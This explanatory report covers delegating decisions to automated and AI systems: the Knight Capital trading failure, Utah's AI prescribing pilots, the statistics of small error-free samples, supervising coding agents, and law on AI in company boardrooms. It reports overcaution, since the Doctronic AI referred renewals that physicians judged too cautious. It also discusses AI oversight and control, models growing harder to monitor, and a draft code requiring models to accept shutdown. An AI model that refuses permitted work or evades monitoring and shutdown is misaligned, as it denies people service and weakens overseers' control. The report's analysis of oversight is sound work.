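If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best division of cases would have sent many more to a radiologist with AI. The argument against joint judgment therefore depends on how these radiologists used the AI, and better training could weaken it. The savings were also calculated from the experiment's data rather than measured in a hospital that ran the system. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was unsure about.

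The meta-analyses offer some support for dividing the work between people and AI, though they mostly concern dividing parts of a task rather than whole cases. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In AutoAnalysis, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both the unaided person and the better of the person or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish cause, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The Swedish trial divided the work only partially, as the AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram but at least one always did.

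Dividing cases between a person and an AI works only if the organisation can tell in advance which will do better on each case. The AI's confidence helps with this if its errors are concentrated in cases where it is unsure. If it is confident when wrong, it will keep cases that it should pass to the person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists what has to be settled in a joint system for scientific research, and much of it applies here: who has proved more competent at each task, who has information that the other lacks, when to accept the AI's answer automatically and when a person must review it.

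Dividing cases also changes who has the right to decide. The AI decides its cases autonomously and the doctors decide theirs without it, so the system as a whole is in the middle of Rao's continuum, although no single decision is. A small change to the rule for assigning cases can transfer authority over thousands of patients.

The best rule will change as the AI improves. If its error rate on the doubtful scans fell from 20 per cent to 10, the AI would be better than the doctors on both kinds of scan, and dividing the cases by its confidence would no longer help. The hospital will discover this only if it keeps comparing the AI with its doctors, for instance by having both separately read a small random sample of all its scans. This would also give doctors some practice on the ordinary scans that the AI now handles.

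## When can a system be left to decide, and how is it then overseen?

An organisation can reasonably leave a decision to a machine if it has measured how well the machine decides, if mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, and if somebody would notice the machine failing. It can then supervise the machine by setting limits in advance, allowing time for a veto, setting up alerts, reviewing samples or keeping a way to stop it. All of these methods miss some failures. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had several of them in place in 2012 and still lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. Utah is now testing how far doctors can safely reduce their involvement while AI prescribes acne treatments.

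### Conditions for handing over a decision

Before the bicycle maker lets its model order parts without approval, it should ask whether a person's approval would come too late, how accurate the model has been, what a bad order costs, whether the company can cancel one, and whether anyone would notice a run of them. The answers affect each other. A rough estimate of the harm from a fault is

errors per hour × cost of each error × hours until somebody stops the machine

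A fast machine makes more errors per hour, so somebody has to stop it sooner. An error costs less if the company can cancel the bad order. Even a slow machine can do a lot of damage if nobody notices the fault.

| Condition | Algorithmic trading | Automatic insulin dosing | Refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a person's approval come too late? | Yes | Often, for instance at night | No |
| Can anyone measure accuracy? | Yes, on past prices | Yes, against later glucose readings | Only for the loans the bank grants |
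| What does an error cost? | Usually little, but errors add up fast | Possibly a life | A lot to the applicant, little to the bank |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, at a loss | Partly | Yes, if someone reopens the case |
| Would anyone notice a failure? | Yes, if someone watches the firm's holdings | Usually, unless the sensor is faulty | Hardly ever |

The designers of a trading program can test it on years of past prices, but such a test leaves out how the program's own orders would affect the market. The main danger is the number of orders, because a program that loses a few dollars on each bad trade can ruin its owner if it makes a thousand of them every second.

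Insulin dosing meets the conditions fairly well if the pump has a maximum dose. A person with diabetes can't wake every few minutes to approve a change, and the glucose sensor soon shows whether the program predicted correctly. But too much insulin can kill, and nobody can remove it from the body, although eating sugar counteracts it. A faulty sensor is especially dangerous because it misleads both the program and anyone who checks the program against the same readings.

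The case for autonomy is weakest for loan refusals. Most applicants can wait a day for a person to look at their application. A bank could easily reverse a wrong refusal, but it rarely learns that the refusal was wrong. If its software turns away five good customers every working day and nobody notices for two years, about 2,500 people will have gone without a loan. Having a loan officer confirm each refusal helps only a little, because the officer rarely learns which refusals were wrong either. The bank could instead grant a random one in 50 of the loans its software would refuse. It would probably lose money on some of them, but if most borrowers repaid, it would know the software was too strict.

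### Ways to supervise a machine that decides

A limit set in advance blocks certain actions. The bicycle maker could forbid its software to order more than 15,000 sets of parts at a time. This limit works at the machine's speed and needs nobody's attention, but it only stops errors that somebody foresaw. The software could still order 14,000 sets when the shops need 7,000. It could also place a permitted order 20 times, so the company needs a limit on the total as well as on each order.

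A veto window is a delay between announcing an action and taking it. It gives no protection if the planner is away, and checking 200 orders a day for two minutes each would take the planner more than six and a half hours. In fast trading, even a one-second window could make an order useless.

Alerts draw a person's attention to unusual cases, so nobody has to watch everything. They miss failures that nobody thought to define as unusual, and over time false alerts can make people ignore true ones too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are bad, and the system sends an alert for 9 of the bad orders and 2 per cent of the good ones. A planner checking these orders would receive about 209 alerts, of which about 200 would be false.

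Reviewing a random sample of a system's decisions afterwards gives an estimate of how often it is wrong. The review comes too late to prevent the errors it finds, and a small sample will probably miss rare ones. A reviewer who picks out cases that look odd may find more errors but can't use them to estimate the overall error rate, because those cases are not typical.

A stop control works only if somebody notices that something is wrong and is willing to use it. Stopping can also do harm. A patient whose insulin pump switches off gets no insulin, and a firm that halts its trading system may still hold shares it never meant to buy. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance who may stop the machine, on what evidence, and who will do its work afterwards.

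### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was involved in about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. Its SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS was conventional software, not AI, but nobody approved its individual orders, so it was autonomous under Rao's test. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how SMARS failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

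In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight computers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of them. That computer still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested the function.

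When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the marker activated Power Peg on the eighth computer, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold.

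The first warning came at 8:01 in the morning, about an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named SMARS and contained the error message "Power Peg disabled". They held the information needed to prevent the loss, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing stopped SMARS from trading when the account exceeded it. If the holdings grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight already had such stops for some of its other trading.

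Senior staff noticed the growing holdings when the market opened. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed holdings from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. They tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven computers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those computers too.

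People could have disconnected SMARS at any time, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Stopping it would have had a cost, since it handled at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. But Knight eventually lost about $10 million for every minute of faulty trading, so a few minutes of diagnosis probably cost far more than a needless stop would have. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

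Knight had already had a smaller accident, though hindsight makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight corrected that system without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC also found that a second technician could have averted the 2012 loss by checking the installation.

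### The Utah prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York-based company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Nolla says that no US state regulator had previously authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, but Utah's Office of AI Policy can arrange for a company to test a product under modified rules. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

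Patients in Utah's AI acne prescription pilot must be at least 18. They pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can only choose from treatments approved in advance. These include creams and other treatments applied to the skin but no oral medicines, and the pilot doesn't cover severe acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

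Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. Under Rao's test, the system moves from augmented to autonomous after the hundredth patient, even if the software doesn't change.

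Published accounts differ on the details. According to a Nolla blog post quoted in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, second-stage reviews take place at least weekly, and the final sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* refers to "the next approximately 500 patients", which would make about 600 in all.

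To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach the required number of patients and spend at least four weeks in the first stage and at least eight in the second. According to Lund, the company also needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Even in the last stage, a physician reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed on to a person. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports, which include the number of patients and any observed outcomes.

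Acne is a sensible place to start because a mistake with a skin cream usually does little harm, and the patient can stop using it. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve move on to a clinician, according to Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser. The check-ins could also catch a failure that causes no side effects, such as the app treating a different skin disease as acne, but they would work less well if the patient stopped answering.

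Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Fadul adds that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. This evidence is useful, but the company has an interest in it. The disagreements also matter much more than the agreements, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether they were preferences for a different cream or dangerous mistakes.

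Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about federal law, which a state can't waive. She asks whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed review by the Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began, questions that would remain even if the app harmed no patients.

### What an earlier pilot found

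Utah had already authorised a similar pilot in January 2026, in which AI from the company Doctronic handles renewals of doctors' prescriptions for 191 common medicines. Physicians check the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

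The rate of agreement rose from 91 to 97 per cent partly because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

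The AI did not renew in the other 28 per cent of cases and referred them to a doctor. Physicians thought 31 per cent of these referrals were too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more, but this may also let more bad renewals through. The company would need to check for both kinds of mistake after such a change.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which physicians agree with each other is a better standard than 100 per cent, because no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. The state also removed one medicine from the list.

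In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. Board members then helped develop the Nolla pilot.

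### What 100 cases without an error can show

A run of cases without an error shows that errors are not very common, but it says little about rare ones. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 3 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, the chance of 100 correct ones in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. Statisticians often reject an assumption if it would give the observed result a chance of less than 5 per cent. By that standard, 100 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

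The table applies the formula to the Nolla and Doctronic pilots and to some larger numbers. The last column gives the chance of seeing no instance of an error that occurs in one case in 1,000.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with them | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 78% |
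| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

If Nolla's AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have a 61 per cent chance of treating its first 500 patients without a serious adverse event, and so of meeting that target for the final stage. At that rate, if the app later treated 100,000 people, it would seriously harm about 100 of them.

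The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, 100 cases with no reported errors are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent. It also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the software stays the same. If the company updates the model or extends the pilot to teenagers, as Fadul hopes to do, the earlier cases become weaker evidence. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which is optimistic because the software may make the same mistake with every patient who has a certain skin condition.

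A pilot of 100 prescriptions is also too small to test the 95 per cent agreement target precisely. An AI that physicians would agree with 96 per cent of the time in the long run would miss the target in about one pilot in five, and one they would agree with only 93 per cent of the time would meet it in about 29 per cent of pilots. The state can reduce both kinds of error by considering how serious each disagreement is as well as how many there are.

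Samples in the final stage have the same weakness. Suppose the app issues 10,000 prescriptions, ten of them dangerously wrong, and physicians review a random 10 per cent. The sample will contain one of the ten on average, but it has a 35 per cent chance of containing none. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch errors that patients notice. The random sample is the main protection against other errors, so reducing it to save money could leave them undetected for a long time.

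This doesn't mean that Utah should require thousands of supervised prescriptions before it lets the AI act alone. Newly qualified doctors don't have to prescribe acne cream 3,000 times under supervision, but they have completed years of training and examinations, and they will never treat 100,000 patients in a year. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that in the Doctronic pilot the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

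The better argument for the small numbers is that errors would do little harm. An undetected error rate of 0.6 per cent would be tolerable for a cream that makes some patients' skin sore, but alarming for a drug that can stop the heart. A pilot of more dangerous medicines would need many more than these 100 and 500 patients.

### Supervising agents that act over many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. A programming agent, for example, might read files, change code, install software and run tests. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of 50 steps are right is only about 60 per cent. Agents often correct their own mistakes, so the real chance of success may be higher. But a person who approves steps one at a time may not notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, because each step can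 seem reasonable on its own.

Usage records show how rarely people refuse a step, but not how often they approve one without reading it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code at 93 per cent, below Anthropic's figure of 97 per cent.

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of this rise may reflect preference rather than growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, points out that Claude Code then required approval for each action by default, and users needed time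 to adjust the settings to their preferences.

People who had used the agent about ten times interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. New users who approve every step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a step. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on it, where they monitor the agent and can step in, though they didn't interrupt most turns.

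Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, which is short enough to watch. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen attentively for that long in case an agent makes a mistake, so supervision of long tasks depends more on what the agent can do.

One way to restrict an agent is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach important files or systems. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off all permission requests takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations.

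A compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only before steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. If only 5 of an agent's 100 steps are like this, the user can read 5 requests carefully instead of clicking through 100. This approach depends on classifying the steps correctly, and a series of harmless-looking steps can still lead to serious damage.

Software can also monitor an agent, but frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes limits on an agent's access especially useful, because they can work even when nobody understands what the agent is doing.

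### Should people keep some authority for good?

In the autumn of 2026, politicians and the heads of AI companies argued over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The conditions for delegating a single decision also apply here but are much harder to meet.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. In The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), Microsoft's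 chief executive compares an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. An authorised person should therefore always be able to stop the model mid-task.

A model that never works around a rule will sometimes fail to do useful work because the rule is badly written. Microsoft accepts this, presumably because people can correct a bad rule later but may be unable to correct a model that has learned to ignore rules.

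On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warns that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He argues that agreeing on limits would be harder once such systems existed. During its G20 presidency in 2027, Britain will seek an international agreement covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

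Five days earlier, Axios had reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

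Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The best argument for handing over more authority is that human decisions also do harm. If a machine diagnoses difficult illnesses far more accurately than doctors, as Microsoft's system did in simulated cases, then insisting on a doctor's decision could lead to avoidable deaths. The same might one day be true of economic policy or disaster relief. People who want to permanently rule out handing over such decisions have to explain why they would accept worse results even after a machine had been shown to decide better.

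One objection to letting a superintelligent AI govern a country is that nobody could prove in advance that it was reliable. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on thousands of past cases, but no superintelligent AI has ever governed a country. People might not notice its mistakes if they relied on it for information, and they might be unable to reverse them if it also controlled the means of removing its authority. Accuracy is also not enough when people disagree about goals. Even if an AI could predict the effects of a tax perfectly, the people who pay the tax would still have a claim to decide whether they wanted those effects.

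These objections are strongest against authority that people can't withdraw. They are much weaker against a self-driving car or an acne app, so Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable. Microsoft's draft is compatible with that distinction, since a model that accepts shutdown can still make many decisions without anyone approving them. The demand that humans "always" keep control is less clear, because Knight's staff could have disconnected their software at any moment but didn't understand what it was doing for 45 minutes.

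The distinction between tasks and government may also gradually weaken. A state could let AI choose which tax returns to audit, then which benefit claims to pay, then which prisoners to release on bail. Each is a task, but together they are a large part of what a government does, and the state might struggle to take them back once it no longer employed people who could do the work. Expiry dates would help because somebody would have to decide to renew each grant of authority. Nolla's permission to prescribe, for example, expires on 5 October 2027.

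## May a company board share or hand over its decisions?

Company directors may use AI to inform their decisions, and they can probably let it make some of them. But in most countries they can't give up the central task of managing the company, and an AI can't legally be a director. Very little company law mentions AI, so scholars have mostly started from Rao's three levels and applied older rules about delegating to people.

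### What directors may delegate

In *Robots in the Boardroom*, Möslein distinguishes AI that supports human directors from AI that replaces them. His support category covers both Rao's assisted and augmented levels. He concentrates on directors because they make a company's most complex decisions. Shareholders usually choose between two options, such as buying or selling, while a board planning strategy may have many more. He asks whether directors may delegate decisions to AI, whether they might have to, and whether an AI could itself be a director.

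Möslein found no statute or court decision on delegating to AI when he wrote in 2017, so he turned to the rules on delegating to people. Many company constitutions allow directors to do this. The UK's Model Articles, a standard constitution for companies, let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit. An AI is neither a person nor a committee, so on a literal reading directors could use it only at the assisted level. Möslein favours a broader reading because the clause is meant to let directors organise management efficiently, and delegating to a machine can help them do so. Mertens is more doubtful that the clause covers AI.

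Directors must keep some powers even if the company's constitution allows delegation. In the New Zealand case *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank*, the judge held that directors may delegate many functions but "cannot delegate the management function itself". Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also require boards to keep duties at the "heart of the management". Most company laws don't define these core duties. The legislative materials behind Swiss law are more exact, and Möslein concludes from them that a board must set the company's strategic goals, choose the means of reaching them and check progress. By that standard, the bicycle maker's board could let a model order tyres but not decide whether to give up bicycles and make scooters.

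Directors must also supervise whatever they delegate, as a judge confirmed in a case about Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. Möslein infers that directors who use AI must choose the system and its tasks carefully and understand roughly how it works, though not every line of code. He would also hold them to standards like those in Germany's rules on algorithmic trading, which require trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders. Without such controls, a company can suffer losses like Knight Capital's.

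Möslein also suggests that people should double-check any decision the AI makes. Taken literally, this would remove most of the benefit of delegating. His more general requirement, that directors oversee the system's selection and activities, is easier to defend.

### How certain is the law at each level?

In a post for a Duke University blog, Mertens assesses Rao's three levels separately. At the assisted level, directors use AI for administrative tasks. Nobody disputes that this is legal, although it may be unclear who is liable if the system causes harm. At the augmented level, AI output informs the board's own judgment, and Mertens finds it less certain that directors have a legal right to rely on it. The autonomous level raises the questions of whether a board may delegate its powers to AI and whether AI may replace a director. Möslein does not distinguish between the first two levels,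 and puts both in a single category of support.

This uncertainty already affects many companies. Mertens cites a study by Ernst & Young for the European Commission, in which 13 per cent of the EU companies that responded said they used AI in the boardroom and another 26 per cent planned to. The companies that responded may be more interested in AI than those that did not.

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, is more confident that the law allows AI at the augmented level. In *Ownership and Trust*, she writes that the law "has nothing against the board asking for support". Mertens sees the lack of specific rules on AI as a gap in the law, whereas Langenbucher thinks courts can adapt the rules on human advisers to cover AI. If she is right, directors have more reason to worry about how they use AI's answers than about whether they may consult it.

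### Could an AI be a director?

British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and German and Delaware law require all directors to be human. Some countries, including Liechtenstein, let a legal entity such as another company sit on a board. An AI is not a legal entity, but Möslein points to research suggesting that people in some countries could set up a company for an AI to control. That company might then be able to sit on a board.

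Even where the law allowed an AI to serve as a director, many of the law's methods for keeping directors honest would stop working. Personal liability deters people because they could lose their money, but an AI has none to lose, and a bonus wouldn't motivate it. It would also have no personal reason to steal from the company, so rules on conflicts of interest would matter less. Möslein expects the law to rely more on checks before an appointment and less on lawsuits afterwards.

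He also argues that an AI director's obedience to rules would be easier to predict than a person's, because experts could inspect its code. That may be true of a simple program that follows written rules. But a language model learns its behaviour from data, so reading its code would tell experts little about what it will advise in an unfamiliar takeover. They would have to test it instead, and tests can easily miss rare errors.

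### VITAL and its successors

In May 2014, news outlets reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, had given an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board and a vote on investments. VITAL never became a director under Hong Kong law. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's founding partner, later said that the human directors treated it as a board member "with observer status". It helped them approve at least two investments. A colleague of Kaminskiy's said at the time that it wasn't yet what people would call AI.

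The original story is still repeated. Bana and Julka (2026) write in *The rise of AI board members*, an International Bar Association article, that VITAL earned "actual voting rights". They cite the same 2017 Nikkei Asian Review article that Möslein cites for VITAL's observer status.

Bana and Julka also describe several later systems, most of which have no vote.

| System | Organisation | Status |
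|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | Observer |
| Einstein, 2018 | Salesforce, United States | Took part in executive meetings |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Observer without a vote |
| Alice Ing, 2024 | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, Australia | Adviser to the board |
| SKAI, 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | Elected member with a vote, on a doubtful legal basis |
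| AI pilot, 2026 | Lloyds Banking Group, United Kingdom | Trial use in the board's work |

The exception is SKAI, which Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced as a voting "digital independent member" of the board. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and the prime minister chairs its board. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, and analyses material that includes the board's decisions since 2008. It joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the next seven meetings, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

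The fund's documents describe SKAI inconsistently. In September, the fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors on a board of eight, and SKAI is not one of the four. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025), a stock exchange notice from that December, put the board at "eight people", including SKAI.

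In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. When an association of minority shareholders questioned SKAI's appointment, Samruk-Kazyna replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who elects the directors but doesn't change the rules on who can be one. He also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting, since a director may not delegate the job to anyone else. This is a practical problem because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote.

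Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. The risk may be small because, by his account, only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can challenge it. The only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from one of those directors.

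SKAI's seat is a more literal case of shared decision rights than anything Rao described, because the AI has one vote and people have the other seven. In Rao's terms, that would make the board as a whole augmented. Under Möslein's division, the seat seems closer to replacement, since an AI occupies a director's place. Mertens calls a board of people and AI a "hybrid board", which avoids choosing between the two labels.

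SKAI's vote may give it little power, because it can change a result only when the other directors are almost evenly split. An observer without a vote, such as Aiden Insight, could have more influence if directors usually adopted its suggestions before voting.

### What happened at Giesswein

*When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) describes the use of AI in executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. Despite the title, the AI had no board seat or vote. Christian Stadler, a professor at Warwick Business School, and Martin Reeves, who chairs a research institute at Boston Consulting Group, joined the meetings for about a year from October 2023.

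The company had serious decisions to make. During this period it decided to outsource all its production, close its Austrian factories, sell a sewing factory in Slovakia and enter the American market. Stadler and Reeves used ChatGPT in three ways and tried at least two versions of each:

- Before a meeting, they gave it the agenda and asked which questions the executives should discuss.
- During a meeting, they wrote prompts about points the executives had just raised and shared the answers.
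- After a meeting, they used it to research questions the executives had left open.

After each trial, the researchers interviewed the two brothers who run the firm. When the researchers just pasted the agenda or the executives' questions into ChatGPT, the executives found its answers commonplace or clichéd. They found the answers very useful when a human adviser, who knew about strategy but had no special knowledge of the firm, guided the conversation.

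The executives particularly valued having to wait for ChatGPT, because it interrupted their discussion and made them stop and think. After decades together, they could almost finish each other's sentences. The interruptions helped most when they discussed closing the factory that had been at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years. ChatGPT also saved time. For example, it produced a rough cost estimate for refurbishing the Slovak plant that was accurate enough for the executives to proceed.

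But the executives also began to rely on ChatGPT's long lists to cover everything, which Stadler and Reeves call a "completeness illusion". It resembles the problem of omissions in AI summaries. Before one announcement, ChatGPT listed many points to deal with but left out the legal implications, which the executives might normally have raised themselves. They found a solution afterwards.

The study covers one company and has no comparison group. It measures how useful the executives found the AI, which doesn't show whether their decisions were better. The useful versions also came with an experienced strategist, who may account for some of the benefit. A fairer test would have given the executives the same strategist without ChatGPT in some meetings. ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since 2023, so its answers to a bare agenda might be less clichéd now.

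*The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes another family company that tried something similar. The European firm, almost 200 years old, used AI to question its directors' answers while it faced two major decisions.

### When courts defer to a board

Suppose the bicycle maker's board opens a second factory because an AI predicted rising demand. Demand falls, the factory closes and the shareholders sue. Under the business judgment rule, a court will usually ask whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome, rather than whether the factory was a good idea. If so, they are not liable, even if the decision turned out very badly.

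Under Delaware's version of the rule, shareholders have to prove that the board failed to gather suitable information, while in Germany the directors have to prove that they did. Directors who prepare poorly can lose the rule's protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware court found that the directors had breached their duty because they had prepared badly, whatever the merits of their decision.

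The rule assumes that directors made the decision themselves. Langenbucher argues in *Ownership and Trust* that the law trusts directors' judgment in return for their "owning" it. A board gives up ownership if it commits, formally or in effect, to following an AI "no matter what". She thinks a board that makes no such commitment may use even a black-box system, whose reasoning nobody can explain.

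Her example is a pharmaceutical company considering research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, what it would cost to check them and how much the company would lose if they were wrong, but they don't need to know how AlphaFold made them. Boards handle uncertain forecasts about customers and markets in the same way.

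Directors have less freedom when the law sets a requirement. Suppose a bank's board installs a black-box system to assess loan applicants and programs it to ignore sex and ethnicity. The system may still discriminate by using first names as a substitute for those characteristics. The board can't treat this as an ordinary business risk, because anti-discrimination law limits its discretion. Depending on how a court interprets that law, blocking the protected characteristics might be enough, or the bank might have to stop using the system.

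Langenbucher combines the two considerations in a grid. A court will examine a board's decision more closely when the law gives the board less discretion and when the board relies more on help.

| Type of decision | Board relies little on help | Board relies heavily on help |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment, such as opening a factory | Lightest review | Closer review |
| Legal duty, such as avoiding discrimination | Closer review | Closest review |

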